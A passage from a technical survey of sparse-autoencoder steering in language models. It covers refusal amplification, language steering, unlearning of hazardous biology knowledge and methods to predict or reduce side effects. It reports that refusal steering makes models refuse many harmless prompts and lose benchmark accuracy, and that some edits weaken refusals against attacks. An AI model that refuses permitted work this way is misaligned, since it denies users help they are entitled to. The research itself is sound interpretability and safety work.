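The larger SAE needed more latents to remove a similar amount of the unwanted concept, as expected if it had divided the concept more finely. This result comes from one pair of SAEs, on a test with known faults. Karvonen and colleagues found that in most of their SAE designs, larger SAEs did worse even when the researchers varied the number of latents removed, so finer division of concepts is probably not the only reason.

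An SAE can also lack a latent for a concept that the model uses. In one attention head, both names in the sentence affected GPT-2's answer, but the SAEs of Makelov and colleagues learned many latents for the once-mentioned names and few for the repeated ones. The vectors for the once-mentioned names were slightly longer. When the team shortened them, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names. A researcher can't directly edit a concept that has no latent, and may not be able to tell from the other latents when another edit has disturbed it.

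Labels don't show where a concept is present but its latent is inactive, because they are based on passages where the latent is active. Before suppressing a concept, it helps to collect passages that clearly contain it and count how many don't activate the chosen latent.

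## Effects on unrelated abilities

Turning up a latent for refusal should make a model decline more requests, but it can also make the model worse at arithmetic, which has no obvious connection to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues were among the first to measure this kind of damage, in late 2024.

### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

The team looked for candidate latents by asking Phi-3 Mini how to make a petrol bomb, and found 52 that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one to 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, which mixes harmful and harmless requests. Latent 22373 raised refusals of harmful prompts the most, so they used it in their main experiments. They tested it at 12 and at a milder 10, because outputs usually began to change above 10.

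This search takes little compute, but it ranks latents only by their effect on the target behavior. With the top-ranked latent, 22373, clamped, the model refused 97% of the harmful prompts and 65% of the harmless ones. With the runner-up, latent 20528, it refused 84% of the harmful prompts and 18% of the harmless ones. The gap between the two rates was 52 points without steering, 32 with the top-ranked latent and 66 with the runner-up, so only the runner-up made refusals more selective.

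The table gives results on the full tests, in percent. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Setting | Harmful refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless refused (XSTest) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33 | 6.03 | 21.60 | 68.80 | 65.00 | 82.50 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.50 | 18.10 | 55.20 | 68.00 | 67.20 | 83.50 |
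| Latent 22373 at 10 | 90.65 | 40.63 | 36.40 | 58.62 | 60.11 | 69.98 |
| Latent 22373 at 12 | 96.02 | 68.36 | 45.60 | 35.98 | 53.82 | 35.56 |
| Latent 20528 at 12 | 79.10 | 19.47 | 34.40 | 57.51 | 55.21 | 76.88 |

At a clamp of 12, refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts rose by 38 points and refusals of harmless ones by 62. Steering cut the average success rate of multi-turn attacks from 55.92% to 32.58%. The safety instruction cut it to 29.36%, with almost no effect on the three benchmarks.

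### Why over-refusal doesn't explain the losses

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among the benchmark answers and found none, which suggests that refusals did not cause the drop in scores. Accuracy also fell in subjects that give the model no reason to refuse, from 89% to 41% in marketing and from 77% to 39% in astronomy. In high school world history it fell from 81% to 27%, about the accuracy expected from guessing.

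The steered model also chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other. The correct answers are spread roughly evenly over the four letters, so always choosing C would score about 25%. If the model did this on a share $q$ of the questions and answered the rest as before, its accuracy would be

$$68.8\,(1-q) + 25\,q$$

which matches the observed 36% when $q$ is about 0.75. The real errors were surely messier, but some of the apparent loss of knowledge may be a loss of the ability to pick the right letter. That can't explain the fall on GSM8K, where the model works out each answer in words.

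Amplifying a latent for Western philosophy could lower benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying refusal did, so the damage is not specific to safety latents. The steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles and answered a question about cancelling a phone subscription with Kant's theory of the self, though it still correctly located the United Nations headquarters. However, the philosophy latent came from the same petrol-bomb refusal, so steering unrelated latents by the same amount would have been a better control.

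The team found the same trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the better of two refusal latents, in percent.

| Clamp | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81 | 3.07 | 67.95 | 68.71 | 78.85 |
| 1.5 | 72.81 | 6.88 | 65.56 | 68.97 | 81.43 |
| 2.5 | 79.97 | 11.85 | 59.09 | 64.59 | 60.65 |
| 3 | 82.23 | 16.19 | 53.13 | 60.25 | 7.05 |
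| 4 | 84.48 | 24.97 | 40.04 | 53.53 | 0.38 |

Between 2.5 and 3, GSM8K accuracy fell by 54 points while MMLU accuracy fell by 6. One wrong step can ruin a long solution. If a problem takes eight steps and the success rate per step drops from 97% to 90%, the share of correct solutions drops from 78% to 43%. But maths accuracy doesn't always fall more. In Phi-3 Mini, steering with latent 20528 lowered MMLU accuracy by 11 points and GSM8K accuracy by only 6.

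### What later studies of refusal found

That study used small models and one fairly small SAE for each. Later work supports its finding on over-refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger steering with refusal latents in Gemma and Llama steadily raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Steering with ordinary refusal directions produced the same trade-off.

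Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) report different benchmark losses in *REINS*. They adapted the 2024 method to Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on harmful requests hidden in plausible contexts. Their own method, also called REINS, sets latents that support the harmful answer to zero and raises refusal latents at the start of the reply. A gated version does this only when the latents active on the prompt resemble those active on known harmful prompts. All figures are percentages. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are harder tests of knowledge and reasoning.

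| Method | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Collapsed text | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Unintended output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| 2024 method | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 6.2 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 35.1 | 26.4 |
| REINS, gated | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 0.1 |

The 2024 method showed almost no side effects on the two benchmarks, but nearly a fifth of its answers to harmful prompts were degenerate, and clear refusals became slightly rarer. A competing team adapted the method and tested it on a base model with little tendency to refuse, so these results may not reflect its best performance.

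O'Brien and colleagues tried gating, in which a separate classifier selects the prompts to steer. With gating, the model refused 85.90% of harmful Wild Guard prompts and 9.10% of harmless ones, and scored 66.19% on MMLU. Gating protects ordinary prompts from the side effects of steering, but it doesn't make the edit itself more specific. A harmless prompt that the classifier flags by mistake still gets the full side effects.

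### Steering the output language

Language is a convenient target because a classifier can check it automatically, and translation has established measures of quality. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, looked for language latents using 1,000 sentences in six languages. For each latent $f$ and language $L$, they compared its typical activity $a$ on a sentence in $L$ with its average activity on the same sentence in the other five languages:

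$$\text{score}_f = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a_{L,i,f} - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k \neq L} a_{k,i,f} \right)$$

The team then added the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by this score, to the hidden state. The model had to translate an English sentence without being told the target language. The team compared this steering with naming the language in the prompt and with editing language neurons, which are individual units whose activity is linked to one language.

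The table averages results over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Each cell gives the percentage of outputs in the target language, then BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Prompting | Language neurons | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 98.4 / 30.9 | 5.2 / 0.9 | 95.8 / 9.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.8 / 34.8 | 25.0 / 5.4 | 91.4 / 11.7 |
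| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8 / 30.7 | 45.0 / 11.2 | 90.6 / 14.8 |

SAE steering produced the target language 92% of the time on average, far more often than language neurons did and slightly less often than prompting. These figures somewhat overstate how well SAE steering works, because the team reported results for the latent that did best on the task for each language.

With steering, BLEU was about a third as high as with prompting. Zwirner and colleagues attribute this to the steered models often continuing to write after finishing a translation. Some repeated the English sentence, and others produced strings like "2.2.2.2". This explanation is plausible because adding 88 tokens of junk to a good 40-token translation would cut the share of matching word sequences to about 31% of what it was, lowering a BLEU score of 32 to 10. But the translations themselves were also worse. One German example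 begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", which has the wrong preposition and word order.

The team also gave Llama-3.1-8B English passages and questions to answer in another language, with 100 questions per language. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Language | Method | In target language | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of answers in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
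| German | Prompting | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Prompting | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Combining steering with prompting clearly worked best. The data are too limited to support the researchers' conclusion, drawn from the last column, that steering left answer quality about the same. Steering alone scored four to seven points below prompting in every language, and the prompting score for Chinese is based on only 20 answers. The prompted model may also have switched language mainly on easier questions.

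*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) isolates language latents using text in only the target language. It pairs each of about 100 sentences with a random sequence of tokens of similar length. Latents active on every real sentence are candidates, but most of them respond to things like punctuation and are also active on the random sequences. Removing those usually leaves fewer than five latents per language. Without this filtering, steering produced the target language about one-eighteenth as often.

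To test these latents, the team removed their directions from Llama's hidden state. For a direction $\hat d$ of length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d$$

Removing a language's top two latents at a layer substantially raised the model's loss on text in that language and hardly changed it on text in the others. This is unusually good evidence of specificity, although the five languages in the main analysis included no pair as close as Spanish and Portuguese. Removing the English latents, however, had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that these models mix English with their general concepts.

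The steering score was the share of outputs in the target language multiplied by the BLEU score of those outputs. Averaged over three models and twelve languages, LangFIR scored 21.8. The next-best steering method, which used the difference between average hidden states, scored 20.5, and naming the language in the prompt scored 30.8. Prompting did worse than LangFIR on questions about English passages, with an F1 score of 10.8 compared with 19.4, because the prompted models nearly always answered in English. In both studies, prompting gave better translations, but steering was more reliable when a long English passage made the model more likely to respond in English.

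### Removing knowledge

Developers sometimes want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and keep everything else, which is called unlearning. Judging whether a method has worked requires measuring its side effects, because a model that had lost all its knowledge would also pass any test of forgetting.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models with the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They clamped biology latents to a negative value, but only at tokens where the latents were already active:

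$$z_f' = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if } z_f > 0 \\ z_f & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one example, a latent for evolution and natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent clamped to zero, the model still gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. With it clamped to about −20, the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. Clamping the latent to values as low as −30 didn't reduce accuracy on questions about unrelated subjects.

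The team then edited 10 to 50 latents at once in Gemma-2 2B and compared the results with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its hidden states on hazardous text. When both methods caused similar forgetting, SAE edits did more damage than RMU to the model's answers on history, geography, computer science and ageing, but seemed to raise its loss on web text less.

Farrell and colleagues also kept the chosen latents as triggers but pushed along the decoder directions of random latents. In Gemma-2 2B, the random directions removed much less knowledge than the chosen latents' own directions and raised the loss more. In the older Gemma 2B, they worked about as well, so the chosen latents in that model may have served mainly to detect biology, and any large push may then have made the answer wrong.

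In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) clamped a refusal latent to a large negative value whenever hazardous-biology latents activated. Accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing, and accuracy on the same four unrelated subjects fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. RMU reduced WMDP accuracy to 31.5% without harming the other subjects. The researchers' combined score is slightly higher for their own method, at 0.82 to 0.81, because the gain from extra forgetting outweighs the penalty for side effects.

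Neither study tested harmless biology, where side effects are most likely, but *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) did. Its method fine-tunes the model to make selected latents less active on hazardous text while keeping its hidden states on harmless text close to the original. The table gives accuracy in percent and fluency on biology prompts on a scale from 0 to 2. The neighbouring questions cover high school and college biology.

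| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Neighbouring biology | All of MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Original | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B | RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2 2B | CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 |

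RMU lowered scores on neighbouring biology by nine points in Llama and over six in Gemma, although it had seemed harmless on unrelated subjects. CRISP lowered them by less than three points in either model. In Llama, CRISP reduced fluency by more than a third but MMLU accuracy by less than a point. The two methods' results were closer on a similar test with computer security.

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier on latent activity to detect when the model is entering a forbidden topic, then replace the answer with "I don't know" without editing any latents. If the classifier wrongly fires on a share $\epsilon$ of harmless cases and each causes harm of at most $U$, the average harm is at most $\epsilon U$. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. However, false alarms are probably most common on topics close to the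 forbidden one, and a broad benchmark contains few questions on those topics. Some of the remaining harm seemed to come from latents for the style of the training answers rather than their subject.

### Choosing an off-target test set

Steering can damage one ability and leave another intact, so a useful test set covers different kinds of ability. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which tests a steering method that doesn't use SAEs, reports almost no loss on MMLU or GSM8K but lower scores on coding and tool use. A reasonable minimum is one multiple-choice test, one task with long reasoning, one with a strict output format, and some ordinary open-ended requests. Anthropic relied on MMLU to set a usable range of steering strengths for Claude 3 Sonnet, but doing so would be risky for a model meant to write code.

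The test set also needs material closely related to the target, such as harmless biology for an edit against hazardous biology, or XSTest for an edit to refusal. Every edit also needs testing on harmful requests, because steering with harmless-looking latents or random directions can weaken a model's refusals. Matching fixed phrases is a poor way to identify refusals in these tests, since the detector in *Look Before You Steer* missed many that were worded differently.

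Tests should apply the edit the same way it will be applied in use, including to the same tokens. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, rival methods at their best settings made the model output fragments of web addresses on MMLU when they edited every token. Editing only the last prompt token did much less harm.

An average can hide damage even when the benchmarks are well chosen. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped both of their refusal latents to 4, the mean of the three benchmarks barely moved, from 72.10 to 72.07, because gains on the other two offset a three-point fall on MMLU. The fall on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, is far too large to be chance, but the two-point gain on GSM8K, which has about 1,300, could easily be noise. GSM8K also rose by two points in their gated experiment, where the classifier should have left nearly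 all the maths prompts unsteered.

The same thing can happen within one benchmark. If $b$ is the share of questions that the model gets right only before the edit and $g$ is the share it gets right only after, then for $n$ questions

$$\Delta = g - b, \qquad \text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{g + b - (g-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose steering changes 12% of answers from right to wrong ($b$) and 10% from wrong to right ($g$) on a test of 1,000 questions ($n$). Accuracy falls by two points with a standard error of 1.5, which looks like no effect, although 22% of the questions are affected. Reporting $b$ and $g$ separately shows these changes. Ding and colleagues also tested the CorrSteer method on Qwen. Qwen's GPQA score rose from 40% to 42%, even though 20.3% of its answers to harmful prompts had collapsed.

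Guessing hides damage too, so Khoriaty and colleagues measure how much of the accuracy above chance survives:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - 0.25}{A_{\text{original}} - 0.25}$$

On this scale, their 3.6-point fall on unrelated subjects is a loss of more than a tenth of the model's knowledge. Farrell and colleagues go further and keep only questions that the model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the options. This reveals any tendency to pick one letter, because always choosing C would be right in six of the 24 orders. The filter leaves just 97 unrelated questions for one model and 300 for the other. It also removes every question on which the edited model could improve, so the remaining questions measure $b$ but not $g$.

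## Why edits spill over and what reduces it

Every later layer takes the edited hidden state as input, so an edit can change any later computation whose input overlaps with the added vector, even if that computation is unrelated to the latent's label. A simple approximation shows what makes this spillover large. Some researchers have used it to look for latents that cause less spillover, while others have built steering vectors from measured effects instead.

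### The first-order account

Let $\phi_j(h)$ be the value of some later unit $j$, as a function of the hidden state $h$ at the edited layer. The unit could be a latent in a later SAE or the score of a possible next token. For a small push $\alpha d_f$, a first-order expansion gives

$$\phi_j(h + \alpha d_f) - \phi_j(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d_f$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ is the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises unit $j$ fastest, and its length measures how sensitive the unit is. Spillover therefore grows with the size of the push, the sensitivity of later units, and the overlap between the edited direction and the directions those units respond to. In the earlier example, a push of 4 with an overlap of 0.6 raised the reading for a second concept by 2.4. The formula was exact there because the reading was a linear function of $h$.

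Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more units than dimensions. Suppose a later layer has $N$ linear units whose gradients have length 1 and are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions. For any push $p$, the squared changes add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} (\nabla\phi_j \cdot p)^2 = \frac{N}{m}\,\lVert p\rVert^2$$

The target unit can account for at most $\lVert p\rVert^2$ of this total, even with the best choice of direction. With 32,768 units and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, that is an eighth. The rest is spread across the other units, each of which typically changes by only about 1.5% of the length of the push.

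Whether such small changes matter depends on thresholds, where the approximation starts to fail. For example, a JumpReLU latent might have a threshold of 1, an input of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.2 with the push. The latent is inactive, so its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change at any strength. A push of 2 raises the input to 0.9 and the latent stays off, but a push of 3 raises it to 1.1 and the latent switches on. Many small overlaps can therefore have no effect while an edit is weak, then suddenly cause side effects as it gets stronger.

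Normalisation causes errors when edits are large. Suppose the model rescales the hidden state to length 1, and a unit then takes the inner product of that state with its own direction. The result is 0.3 before the edit, and the unit's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with the edited direction. If the edit adds a vector that is perpendicular to the hidden state and $r$ times as long, the result becomes $(0.3 + 0.1r)/\sqrt{1+r^2}$.

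| Relative push $r$ | Change predicted by the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.010 | +0.008 |
| 0.57 | +0.057 | +0.010 |
| 1 | +0.100 | −0.017 |
| 3 | +0.300 | −0.110 |

The prediction is already more than five times too large at a relative strength of 0.57, which worked best in the Eiffel Tower demonstration. At a relative strength of 1, the prediction has the wrong sign, because the push dilutes what was already in the hidden state faster than it adds anything.

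The gradient also depends on the text, because attention and normalisation respond differently in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues point out that a latent's decoder direction determines the immediate change to the hidden state but not how later layers pass that change on. A first-order account also implies that the effects of several edits add up, which would not explain a new kind of failure like the placeholder recipes Qwen wrote when three latents were suppressed together. The formula describes a single prediction, whereas in generated text each altered word becomes part of the input for the next.

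### Forecasting side effects before steering

Motivated by the formula, Duan (2026) asks in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* whether easily computed statistics can predict which latents will steer with few side effects. The study covers 300 latents in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It does not test the formula itself.

For each latent, Duan added the decoder direction once ($\alpha = 1$) at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the latent strongly, some were random, and in others it was inactive or nearly so. Duan chose addition to avoid the sign reversals that clamping can cause. Each run gave a vector $\Delta\ell_i$ of changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, and changes $\Delta u_{ij}$ in a panel of frequently active latents one to four layers later. From these come the two measures,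 stability $S$ and collateral spread per unit of effect $\tilde C$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta\ell_i, \overline{\Delta\ell})\right|, \qquad \tilde C = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \#\{j : |\Delta u_{ij}| > 0.05\}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\Delta\ell_i\rVert}$$

Stability is high if the edit changes the output along the same line in every passage, even if the sign differs. Collateral spread is the number of later latents that moved noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the output. It doesn't measure specificity in the usual sense, because it isn't defined relative to a target effect. The denominator includes every change in the output, wanted or not, so a latent that disturbs thousands of irrelevant tokens can still get a low collateral score.

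The predictors need no steering:

- **Geometry** covers the lengths of the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and crowding, measured much as in *Look Before You Steer*.
- **Activity** covers how often the latent is active and how its values are distributed.
- **Co-activity** covers which other latents tend to be active at the same time.
- **The direct-logit footprint** is a logit-lens estimate of how much the push changes token scores.

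Duan fitted a linear regression on these statistics, except the strength of the latent's natural activity, and tested it on held-out latents. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values. Here, stability is the signed cosine, and collateral is the raw count of later latents that changed.

| Model | Stability | Collateral | Strongest single predictor of a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
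| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding: more collateral |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct-logit footprint: more collateral |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Encoder length: higher stability |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct-logit footprint: more collateral |

Averaged over eight measures, these forecasts outperformed ones based only on how often a latent is active, by 0.19 in Gemma and by 0.39 to 0.45 in the other models. They might have worked only by identifying latents with large effects, so Duan also removed the part of stability that effect size and natural activity could explain. Much of the predictive power remained in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the forecast of $S$ was close to useless both before (0.03) and after this adjustment.

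### What screening achieved

Duan also tested whether the forecasts help in choosing latents, which a good correlation doesn't guarantee. The test ranked unseen latents by predicted cleanliness, a score that rises with stability and falls with collateral. The 25 to 32 highest-scoring latents formed a "clean" group and the lowest-scoring formed a "messy" group, matched on predicted effect size. Duan then steered with both groups on new passages. Bold marks differences that were statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests.

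| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral per effect, clean | Collateral per effect, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | **0.610** | **0.538** | **3.486** | **4.010** |
| Pythia-70M | **0.879** | **0.803** | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | **0.433** | **0.450** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | **0.209** | **0.281** |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its collateral result is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The Llama result is the most convincing evidence on collateral because the clean group disturbed 26% fewer latents per unit of effect, the difference remains significant after correction, and the two groups changed the output by almost exactly the same amount. In Pythia, the clean group was more stable but also had larger effects, so the groups were not fully matched on effect size.

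The Gemma result is weak. Its collateral score fell by only 4%, and a group of randomly chosen latents scored 0.434, about the same as the clean group. Random latents are the fairer comparison, since nobody would deliberately pick the latents with the worst forecasts. In Gemma, then, screening helped avoid the worst latents but didn't find unusually good ones. In GPT-2, the clean group was significantly more stable than the random group, but its lower collateral score (3.49 against 3.83) could have been due to chance.

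Gemma may also have had little stability to forecast. With signs kept, the stability of its clean group was 0.096 over 256 passages. Even if 256 changes in the output were perpendicular and equally large, each would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$ with their average. Gemma's edits also changed the output by nearly the same amount in every group, about 0.07 per token score. Changes that small could partly be numerical rounding, though this is a guess.

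The main experiments used only weak pushes. In the three smaller models, the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities moved, was at most 0.007. Duan tried other strengths only in GPT-2, where the advantage in stability held at 0.5, 1 and 2, but the advantage in collateral was no longer significant at 2. The forecasts therefore apply to the range where a first-order account should work best, and it is unclear how well they would hold at strengths that visibly change the text.

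### Why no single predictor carries over

According to the formula, spillover depends on the gradients of later units. The predictors are substitutes for those gradients that take less compute, and how well each one works depends on the model, the layer and the SAE.

Decoder length, for example, can't predict anything in three of the four SAEs, because all their decoder directions have the same length. In the Llama SAE the lengths vary, and adding a longer direction once makes a larger edit, so length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with effect size. Length probably also explains part of the direct-logit footprint's success in Llama, because a longer direction has a larger footprint.

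The footprint leaves out everything the model computes between the edit and the output. This matters less in Pythia-70M, where Duan edited the fifth of six layers, than in Gemma-2 2B, where half the model came after the edit. Crowding can have a larger effect where it is higher, and it averaged 0.39 in the GPT-2 SAE but only 0.18 in Gemma's. These explanations fit the results, but the four settings differ in model, SAE design and depth at once, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

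Duan repeated the Llama experiment using an SAE with 128,000 latents instead of 32,000, keeping the model and layers the same. The regression still predicted side effects much better than activity alone did. But screening with the full set of predictors no longer produced a significant difference on either main measure, and screening with the footprint alone improved only stability. Anyone using this method will therefore probably need to refit it for each SAE, which means steering with a few hundred latents first.

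### Crowded latents: less force, more disturbance?

In GPT-2, editing latents with more crowded decoder directions tended to disturb a larger number of later latents (rank correlation 0.47). *Look Before You Steer* found that crowded latents tended to need a smaller push to increase refusals. Both results follow from the first-order account. Pushing along a crowded direction also pushes along its neighbours, which helps if they promote the target behaviour and is spillover otherwise.

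Crowding could therefore make steering either cleaner or messier. Suppose a crowded latent needs a push of 2 and has an average overlap of 0.4 with unrelated units, while an isolated latent needs a push of 5 and has an overlap of 0.2. Steering the crowded latent then changes the unrelated units by 0.8, and steering the isolated one changes them by 1.0, so the crowded latent is slightly cleaner. If the crowded latent needed a push of 3, the change would be 1.2 and it would be messier than the isolated one.

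Neither study settles which case is more common. Duan steered every latent by the same amount, measured changes in other latents on Wikipedia text, and found the link with crowding mainly in GPT-2. The refusal study did not include GPT-2 or measure side effects. In Gemma-2 2B, which both studies tested at different layers, crowding measures alone only weakly predicted Duan's count of collateral changes (0.17). A direct test would steer each latent at the smallest strength that achieves a set on-target effect, then count what else changes.

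### SAE-Targeted Steering

One can also measure side effects, rather than predict them from the SAE's weights, and design the steering vector accordingly. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) does this with a method called SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS). The method uses the SAE to measure the effects of steering, and the vector it adds need not be the decoder direction of any latent.

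Their measurements show why a decoder direction can be a poor choice. One latent in Gemma-2 2B is active on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, and the month latent itself was not among the ten latents that increased most. The latent that increased most has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens. Steering with another latent, active on the word "say", increased a latent for "hello". In both cases the steered model wrote what tends to follow the text on which the latent is active, as Arad and colleagues also observed.

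The method has four steps:

1. Take a steering vector $x$ of length 1 and find the strength at which it raises the model's prediction loss by 0.5.
2. Generate many short texts with and without this push. Run the texts through the model up to the edited layer, apply the SAE, and average each latent's activity. The difference between the two averages is the effect vector $y$, with one entry per latent.
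3. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder directions of a larger SAE on the same layer, and fit a linear map $\hat y = xM + b$.
4. To target latent $j$, take column $M_j$ of the map, subtract a correction for $b$, and scale the result to length 1:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

The matrix $M$ has the same role as the gradients in the first-order account, but it is estimated from text generated at a useful steering strength, so it averages over thresholds, normalisation and the way each new word affects the next. The term $b$ captures changes that occur with any steering vector, mainly in latents that are active on a large share of tokens or respond to the start token.

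The researchers say they aim to move the target latent while leaving the others unchanged, but the formula uses only the target's column and leaves out the predicted effects on all other latents. Suppose there are two latents, the target with $M_1 = (1, 1)$ and another with $M_2 = (0, 1)$. Ignoring $b$, the formula gives $s = (0.71, 0.71)$, which raises the target by 1.41 and the other latent by 0.71. The vector $(1, 0)$ would raise the target by 1 and leave the other unchanged.

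Chalnev and colleagues tried the equivalent of that exact solution, using the pseudoinverse of $M$, and it scored much worse than their formula, averaging 0.120 over nine topics compared with 0.360. One likely reason is that a vector with 2,304 coordinates can't hold all 16,000-plus latents fixed, and trying to do so amplifies errors in the fitted map.

They attribute the formula's success to the first step. A direction that strongly disturbs the model reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so its recorded effect on the target is small. $M_j$ therefore favours directions with a large effect on the target for a fixed amount of damage. This protects against general damage to the model's predictions, but it doesn't specifically protect related concepts.

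### How well SAE-TS worked

Chalnev and colleagues steered the base version of Gemma-2 2B at layer 12 while it continued the words "I think". GPT-4o mini gave each text one rating for being on topic and another for coherence. The score is the product of the two ratings, each rescaled from 0 to 1, at each method's best steering strength. Each contrastive vector is the difference between the average hidden states on positive and negative examples.

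| Topic | Contrastive vector | Plain latent | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| Weddings | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| Anger | 0.167 | 0.081 | 0.242 |
| Christian | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| Average of nine topics | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| Average of nine topics, Gemma-2 9B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

SAE-TS did best on seven of the nine topics in the 2B model. In the 9B model it had the best average, but contrastive vectors beat it on four topics. The plain London latent never made the 2B model mention London, even at high strengths. This limits how far the comparison generalizes, because the researchers chose latents by relevance, at a layer near the middle of the model. Plain latents selected by output score in a later layer would have been harder to beat.

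Another variant computes the single rotation that best maps all the decoder directions onto the columns of $M$, then applies it to each decoder direction. The rotated directions averaged 0.312, compared with 0.129 for the unrotated ones, which suggests that decoder directions and effective steering vectors differ in a systematic way. The rotation makes it possible to steer with latents whose effects nobody has measured, as long as they come from the same layer.

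Similar decoder directions are also an unreliable sign of similar effects. In an early experiment on the original Gemma 2B, researchers searching by hand for wedding-related latents found 5 through both kinds of similarity, 2 only through similar decoder directions and 11 only through similar effects, including latents for venues and photography. A forecast based on crowding would miss many such connections.

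The evaluation measured coherence but not how many other latents changed or how steering affected related topics and unrelated abilities. It is therefore good evidence of better steering at a given text quality, but weak evidence of fewer side effects. Some side effects were still visible at strengths well above the best one, where the London vector made the model write almost exclusively about fashion and art exhibitions in London.

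As the strength increased, the coherence rating first rose from 0.64 to about 0.71, above that of the unsteered model. The correction for $b$ alone produced a similar rise and also filled the text with proper nouns. The researchers suspect that the judge may simply have rated such text as more coherent.

The best strength for London was 100, which is 100 times the strength Duan used at the same layer of the same model. Duan's forecasts therefore apply to much weaker edits than those used in ordinary steering.

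### Targeting several latents

SAE-TS needs someone to pick the target latent, and an SAE may split a concept among several latents. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose the target from examples instead. Their method compares each latent's average activity on desired and undesired texts, then discards latents that are active on more than 1% of inputs or respond most strongly to the start token. It keeps the few latents with the largest increases on the desired texts and applies the linear map from SAE-TS to them.

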